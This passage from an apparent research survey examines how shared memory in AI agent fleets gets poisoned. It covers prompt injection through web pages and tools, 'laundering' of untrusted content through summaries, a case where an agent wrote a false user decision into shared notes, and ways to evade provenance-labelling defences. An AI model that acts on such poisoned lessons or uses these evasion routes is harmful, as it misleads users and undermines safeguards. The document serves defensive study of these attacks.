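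*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) studies hidden text aimed at AI in GitHub issues, code changes, comments and project descriptions, where coding agents do most of their reading. Some projects use such text to coordinate their own agents, so an agent on GitHub can't assume that a hidden instruction is hostile. An agent that ignored all hidden instructions would also ignore those from honest maintainers.

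### The nearest case to harm in a fleet

No case has come to light in which an honest agent took a harmful lesson from a poisoned source and passed it on to other agents in a real fleet. The nearest is a mistake with no known attacker. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) describes reading an agent's reasoning during a software task and seeing it say that Ward had decided the work should be done in a certain way. Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. He stopped the agent, which was unsure where the claim had come from. An earlier agent had written it into a document that later agents used. The agent corrected the document and carried on.

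| Report | Who wrote the harmful text | How it reached memory | Whose memory | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Legitimate businesses | Honest assistants, after their users clicked a link | One user's | Possible, but nobody counted changed memories |
| Unit 42, travel assistant | Unit 42's researchers | An honest assistant's summary | One user's | Shown on a test system |
| Unit 42, live websites | Scammers, site owners and pranksters | No known case | None | Attempts only |
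| Khodayari and colleagues, Google | Mostly site owners | No known case | None | Attempts only |
| Ward | An earlier agent, apparently by mistake | The agent wrote it directly | Shared by agents working for one person | Averted, because Ward was watching |

Ward's case may not be an honest relay, because nobody knows what the earlier agent had read, and it may have invented the false decision itself. The case is also one developer's account of one note. But the store was shared, the writer was apparently honest, and a single entry was enough to steer a later agent, with no vote or average in between. As with Microsoft's buttons, the note also carried a false attribution to the user, whose word an agent has most reason to accept.

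The lack of a reported case in a fleet is weak evidence that fleets are safe. Outside researchers can scan websites and email, but a company's lesson store is private, and a company that found a bad lesson there would have little reason to announce it. It might not find the lesson at all. Ward noticed his only because he happened to be reading at the right moment. An agent that turns off the certificate check still completes its install, so no failure prompts anyone to investigate.

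Fleets may also have encountered few attacks so far. At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured, 100 agents that each read 50 random pages a month would together encounter an instruction aimed at AI about once every two years. Most of these instructions would be attempts to disrupt or deter scrapers, which would rarely make a plausible lesson. Even an unprotected fleet could easily go several years without an incident, unless someone targeted the pages its agents read.

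## Tests of defences that track the source of a lesson

A company can judge a shared lesson by the agent that wrote it or by what that agent had read. K. J. Biba set out a rule about reading in a 1977 report on data integrity for the MITRE Corporation. Each program and piece of data has an integrity level, and a program may neither read data below its own level nor write data above it, so a program that reads low-integrity data may not write high-integrity data. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) treats the rule as an ancestor of current defences for agent memory.

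An agent that browses the web constantly reads low-integrity data, so under Biba's rule it could write only low-integrity lessons, however honest it is. The 30 agents that recorded "turn off the certificate check" could not have put that lesson where other agents would act on it without question. The rule does not use f, so it works the same way whether the company has no malicious agents or ten. It would also downgrade everything the fleet learned from sound pages.

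GitHub's limit on whose actions can create memories is a check on the writer of a lesson rather than its source. Attesting a client's software and excluding clients that send bad updates are also checks on the writer. Under such checks, a lesson is trusted as much as whoever wrote it down. Louck calls any step that hides the untrusted origin of content, without a trusted party vouching for it, laundering. For example, an agent can summarise a web page in its own words, a trusted tool can return text that an attacker controls, or several untrusted entries can look like agreement. The 30 relays launder the page's advice when they write it up.

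### Poison that passes through a trusted tool

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) directly compares the two ways of assigning trust. The memory holds a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as which database a project uses. Each new statement shifts the probabilities according to its reliability r, which is the lower of the trust placed in its channel and the confidence of its wording. Channel trust caps r because anyone can write confidently. When Singh phrased a false claim in the style of "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", the model that rates wording gave it 0.96 on average, against 0.25 for hedged versions.

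If there are only two possible answers, a statement multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by r/(1 − r), where r is the trust given to its channel. At r = 0.2, the level that Singh gave the attacker's channel, each false statement divides those odds by four, so repeating it works against the attacker. In 400 simulated trials per setting, 50 false statements never overturned a belief that rested on four trusted ones. One false statement was enough to overturn the belief in a memory that keeps the latest statement, and ten were enough in a memory that follows the majority. The protection holds for any number of false statements if the channel's trust is at most 0.5, and it fails above about 0.55.

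Singh then sent the same false statements through a tool the agent trusted, which had taken in the attacker's data. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the statements inherited the tool's trust level and 0% of the time when they kept the low trust level of their original source. Tests on a small coding assistant working on one repository gave the same results.

In a fleet, an honest relay plays the same role as the tool. A store that trusts a lesson as much as the agent that wrote it is in the 100% case, even if every agent deserves that trust. The 0% figure is weaker evidence about practice, because Singh did not build software that tracks content through a tool. The simulation assigned the correct label and was given each channel's trust level in advance. Once correctly labelled, laundered poison is the same as ordinary low-trust poison, which the memory already resisted.

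The same ceiling also blocks true corrections. When they arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest setting. At r = 0.3, with two possible answers, each true correction cuts the odds of the true answer by more than half, so repeating it raises the odds of the old answer. If another website warned that turning off the certificate check is dangerous, the memory would discount the warning as heavily as the bad advice.

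### How MemLineage keeps a label through summaries and sessions

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes software that does part of what Singh left out. It gives every memory one of four labels, numbered from least to most risky: Trusted (0), Derived-Trusted (1), Derived-Untrusted (2) and External (3).

1. The agent reads the troubleshooting page, and the system stores the text as an entry with the label External.
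2. The agent retrieves the entry and writes a note in its own words. The system has kept a list of what the agent just retrieved, and it records those entries as the note's parents. Each parent gets a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the note.
3. The note takes the riskiest label among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ. Here that is External, although the agent wrote every word.
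4. The system signs the whole record, including the label and the list of parents, with the writer's key and adds it to a log that can only grow. Anyone who changes the label later breaks the signature.
5. In a later session, the system checks the signature and shows the model the note together with its label. Before a sensitive action, such as running code or sending money, a gate checks whether the action rests on an entry with a risky label.

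Step 3 repeats for every new summary, so the label passes from the page to the note, then to the lesson, and then to any lesson based on that one. Ouyang and Hou prove that a risky label survives a chain of any length if every weight along the chain is above τ.

MemLineage was tested against three scripted attacks, with fixed programs in place of language models, and stopped all three. A system that only checked signatures stopped poison from an unregistered writer but let through poison that a registered agent had retrieved or summarised. In a test with real language models, an agent summarised an untrusted document in one session and used only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-codex carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage. The samples are small, and a third model, GPT-5.2, never carried out the action even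 without a defence.

The proof depends on the weights. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything in the agent's context, so the label cannot fade, but it also marks notes that the risky page did not influence. Alternatively, a second language model can score each parent's influence. If its score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with every rewriting, the scores are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ = 0.3, the label is lost at the fifth rewriting. When no parent passes the threshold, MemLineage by default gives the new entry the highest label, Trusted, even if the entry derives from the risky page.

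Ouyang and Hou show that an attacker could exploit this default by having the agent save a memory without a recorded parent, by diluting the page's influence among sound parents, or by relying on a long chain. Stricter settings closed all three gaps, but one of these settings, which blocks any sensitive action based on a memory without parents, also blocked a reminder that the user had saved directly.

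Louck argues that any defence that relies on such links is unsound because an attacker can influence them. In tests on three models, a rule to trust entries of unclear origin let through 78% of attacks made through summaries and 74% of attacks made through a trusted tool. A rule to refuse those entries stopped the summary attacks but still let through 74% of the tool attacks, and it blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. Louck's own system treats anything derived from untrusted input as untrusted, even if it is the output of a trusted tool, and had an attack success rate of 0%.

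These figures overstate the difference between the two designs. Louck wrote simplified versions of the rival defences, and marking everything that comes from untrusted input is much the same as giving every parent a weight of 1. The main difference is whether a model's judgment can remove a label.

Much of the objection that a label disappears when a model paraphrases also doesn't apply to these two systems, because they keep the label in a record separate from the text. Louck tested this with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of cases without the defence and in none with it, and 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through either way. The defence still has a gap when a model pieces together a value from several fragments in its own reasoning, because the software cannot observe that step.

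### Records of who wrote a lesson

*SuperLocalMemory* keeps a different kind of record and gives every agent a trust score. The score starts at 1, and an agent that falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete. Each signal changes the score by δ/(1 + 0.01n), where n is the number of earlier signals. For example, δ is +0.01 for consistent writing, −0.02 for a write that contradicts others and −0.03 for flagged content. In simulations with a related score, nine ordinary agents ended at about 0.95 and one poisoner at 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then turned malicious ended at 0.25, low enough for the system to block it.

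Neither simulation included an honest relay, which would probably keep a good score. Each of the 30 relays wrote one bad lesson among many sound ones, and after the first few had recorded the advice, the others' lessons agreed with the existing record. The scoring instead puts agents that disagree at risk. By the published formula, an agent with a score of 1 that only corrected the established lesson would lose its right to write after about 42 corrections.

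For each memory, the system records the agent that created it, the connection the agent used, the agent's score at the time and every later edit, so a company can find everything one agent wrote. The system does not record which pages the agent had read, so the company could not find every lesson that came from the troubleshooting page.

The defence in *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) protects a store whose operator may be compromised. Agents sign the records of their sessions, and the server combines these into workflows, which are reusable plans. An agent that downloads a workflow also downloads some of the signed records behind it. It checks the signatures, then has a language model compare each step of the plan with the records, and accepts the step only if a large enough share of the records support it. If an attacker changes the stored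 plan, its steps no longer match the records. Without protection, such changes lowered agents' accuracy by up to 73 percentage points. The defence detected about 80% of the changes.

Li and colleagues assume that honest agents produced most of the records behind any workflow. This assumption holds for the edited page, because all the agents that relay it are honest. If the server built a workflow from the 30 relays' sessions, the signatures would be valid, as with signed lessons, and nearly all the records would support turning off the check. The server also filters out records that differ from the rest, which could remove those of an agent that found the correct fix. However, a session record contains the inputs and outputs of each step, so it could supply the list of pages that a source label needs, though Li and colleagues do not use it that way.

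Source labels still require trust in the writer. MemLineage assumes that nobody has tampered with the software that records an entry's parents. An honest relay runs that software and reports its sources accurately, but an attacker who runs an agent can leave out the real source or invent a better one. Attestation is more useful here than as a direct defence against poisoned data, because it can confirm that an agent runs software that records what it reads.

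### False statements that contain no instruction

Some defences examine the text of a memory for signs of an attack. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this approach on Aegis, a memory system developed by Karunanidhi's company. A language model wrote false statements about the user in the style of ordinary chat, such as that the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The statements contained no instructions, and nobody refined them to get past the defences. Karunanidhi added 360 of them, about 1.2% of the total, to a standard test of long-term memory.

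Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The system's filter, which catches 83% of indirect prompt injections, refused none of the 360. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter would not help, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one and the filter has nothing else to check it against. The advice to turn off the certificate check is a little easier to recognise, since a security specialist would know it is dangerous, but most false advice would not stand out.

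Aegis has a second defence, which ranks memories by how closely they match the question and by the trust placed in their channel. Leaving out smaller terms, the score is

w_s · similarity + w_t · trust,

where trust is 0 for untrusted channels and 0.7 for ordinary conversation. An untrusted memory ranks higher if its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7 · w_t/w_s. With the weights that Aegis shipped (0.60 and 0.15), this margin was 0.175. The false statements used the wording of the questions and had an advantage of about 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.54.

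| What the memory contained | Accuracy without source ranking | Accuracy with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine conversations and false statements | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The same, with 19% of the material harmless but also marked untrusted | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false statements, but the passages with the answers marked untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70% figure is too favourable, because the ranking also removed harmless passages unrelated to the answers. In the last row, at the opposite extreme, the new weights give an untrusted memory that matches the question perfectly a lower score (0.45) than an ordinary one with a similarity of only 0.5 (0.47). No passage containing an answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions, and it mostly replied that it did not know.

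A fleet that learns from the web is probably closer to the last row than to the others. Agents usually learn about a failed install from documentation, forums or error messages, so nearly every useful lesson has an outside source somewhere in its history. Excluding all such content would leave little to share. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, which would resemble clipping in federated learning, but has not built this. A limit for each page would also stop 30 copies of one page's advice from crowding out everything else.

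### Outside content that can inform but not authorise

Other designs let agents read outside content but restrict what it can cause. With Ouyang and Hou's gate, a company can specify which sources may set each part of a sensitive action. An agent paying a bill may read an attacker's note, but only the bill can set the recipient. They compared this gate with a simpler one, which refuses any sensitive action when untrusted text is present, on 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material. None of the tasks succeeded under the simpler gate, while nine succeeded under Ouyang and Hou's, which blocked the attacker's value in all 13.

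Louck allows an action that depends on an untrusted value if two independent trusted parties, such as a company's supplier registry and its bank, confirm the value, or if the user approves that exact action. Without the option of confirmation by trusted parties, agents completed 77% of tasks, down from 96%.

These rules suit payments better than coding advice, because there is an official record for a bank account but usually none for the best response to a failed install. Nearly every coding lesson leads to a command, and MemLineage counts running code as a sensitive action. The gate might therefore stop an agent each time it applied a lesson from the web, and users who have to approve dozens of commands a day may stop reading them. Louck leaves open how often two independent trusted sources exist for routine actions.

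### What PerMIT proves

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest proofs. Its system trusts only what the user types and exact values confirmed at a gate. The main agent never reads untrusted memory directly. A separate model without access to tools searches the memory, and the main agent receives a handle that it can pass on but not open. The gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or a language model decides whether to approve the value.

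Jiang and colleagues prove that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. They also prove that if two runs have the same typed input and randomness but different untrusted content, the agent behaves identically in both as long as the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions. Untrusted content can therefore influence the agent only through what appears at the gate. The proof checker Lean has verified the core of both theorems for a single user.

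The theorems assume that labels correctly reflect where content came from, that stored text cannot change, and that the gate displays values faithfully. They also count any user approval as authorisation, even an unwise one, so if a user approves the command that turns off the certificate check, both theorems hold but the install is still unsafe. An approval also remains valid for the same value and tool in later tasks. On a benchmark of memory attacks, a version of the gate that approved everything let through 0% to 10% of attacks, depending on the model, and versions that used a language model as the judge let through none.

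For shared memory, PerMIT counts approvals. Once N users have approved an entry, later users can skip the gate. Jiang and colleagues limit the probability that a poisoned entry gets this far without a dispute to

(1 − q)^(N − f),

where f is the number of identities the attacker controls and q is a lower limit on each honest reviewer's chance of catching the poison. A further term covers entries that a reviewer disputed and a panel then cleared. With N = 10, q = 0.5 and no attackers among the users, the expression gives about 0.1%.

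The edited page has f = 0, the best case in this formula. But q has to hold for each reviewer even when all the earlier ones have missed the poison. If the reviewers have all read the same page, the tenth is likely to make the same mistake as the first nine. The theorem then allows only a q close to zero, so the limit is close to 100%. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that correlated errors raise the risk, and recommend reviewers with different models and users.

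The live test did not follow this recommendation, because in each run a single model family both wrote and reviewed the shared entries. In runs with up to 90 agents, the community approved none of the 12 injected attacks, and two of the three model families did significantly better on new tasks with the shared knowledge. The attacks were direct injections, though, and plausible bad advice would be a harder test for reviewers from the same model family.

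### Counting sources instead of contributors

The usual majority guarantee fails for the edited page, but it might hold if n were the number of independent sources and f the number of bad ones. In the earlier example, six of ten clients had read one page and sent 5 instead of 1, and a trimmed mean over clients gave 3.67. Suppose the other four had each read a different accurate page. Taking one value per source gives 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The average is 1 after dropping the highest and lowest values. One of the five sources is bad, so f/n is one fifth.

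Counting sources also keeps the corrupted share at 2%, the fraction of pages assumed to be poisoned in the exposure calculation, however many pages the agents read.

One requirement is that every lesson records everything that contributed to it, including other lessons. A list of parents like MemLineage's would do this. The new records in the earlier feedback loop would then trace back to the page and not count as new sources.

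Someone also has to decide when two sources are independent. Louck counts two trusted parties as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared data source. In a test with three models, Louck let an attacker compromise some of the parties whose confirmation the system required.

| What the attacker compromised | Confirmations required | Attack success, simple count | Attack success, related parties counted once |
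|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two parties that share a domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent parties | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two independent parties | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The second row is the closest to a shared page, and counting related parties as one removed the risk. But Louck's system had only a few parties and a record of each one's domain. On the open web, an attacker can copy the advice to new sites and reword it, and honest sites also copy from one another. In the example with four sound pages, an attacker with four pages would account for half of the pages. A company could count only sources it has approved in advance, much as federated learning can require clients to register, but the guarantee would then cover only those sources.

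Lessons that draw on many pages are harder to count. If one poisoned page among 50 is enough to corrupt a lesson, then by the exposure calculation 64% of the lessons may be corrupted. To get around this, a company could adapt the method of Cao and colleagues, who assigned clients to groups and took a majority vote among the groups' models. The company could assign websites to groups, let each session read from only one group, and keep a separate lesson store for each group. A poisoned site could then affect only one store. If 18 of 25 stores gave one answer and seven gave another, five poisoned sites could not change the majority.

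The proof would still apply, but the drawbacks would be serious. Agents could not compare pages from different groups while working, and each group would need enough good material on every topic. None of the defences above works this way, so there is no evidence yet on how much the quality of the lessons would decline.

Even a reliable count would only show what most sources say. If most websites repeat the same outdated advice, the majority will be wrong even without an attacker. A lesson about a rare tool may have only one source, perhaps the developer's own documentation. There is then no majority to rely on, so the store would have to test the advice directly or share it as unconfirmed.
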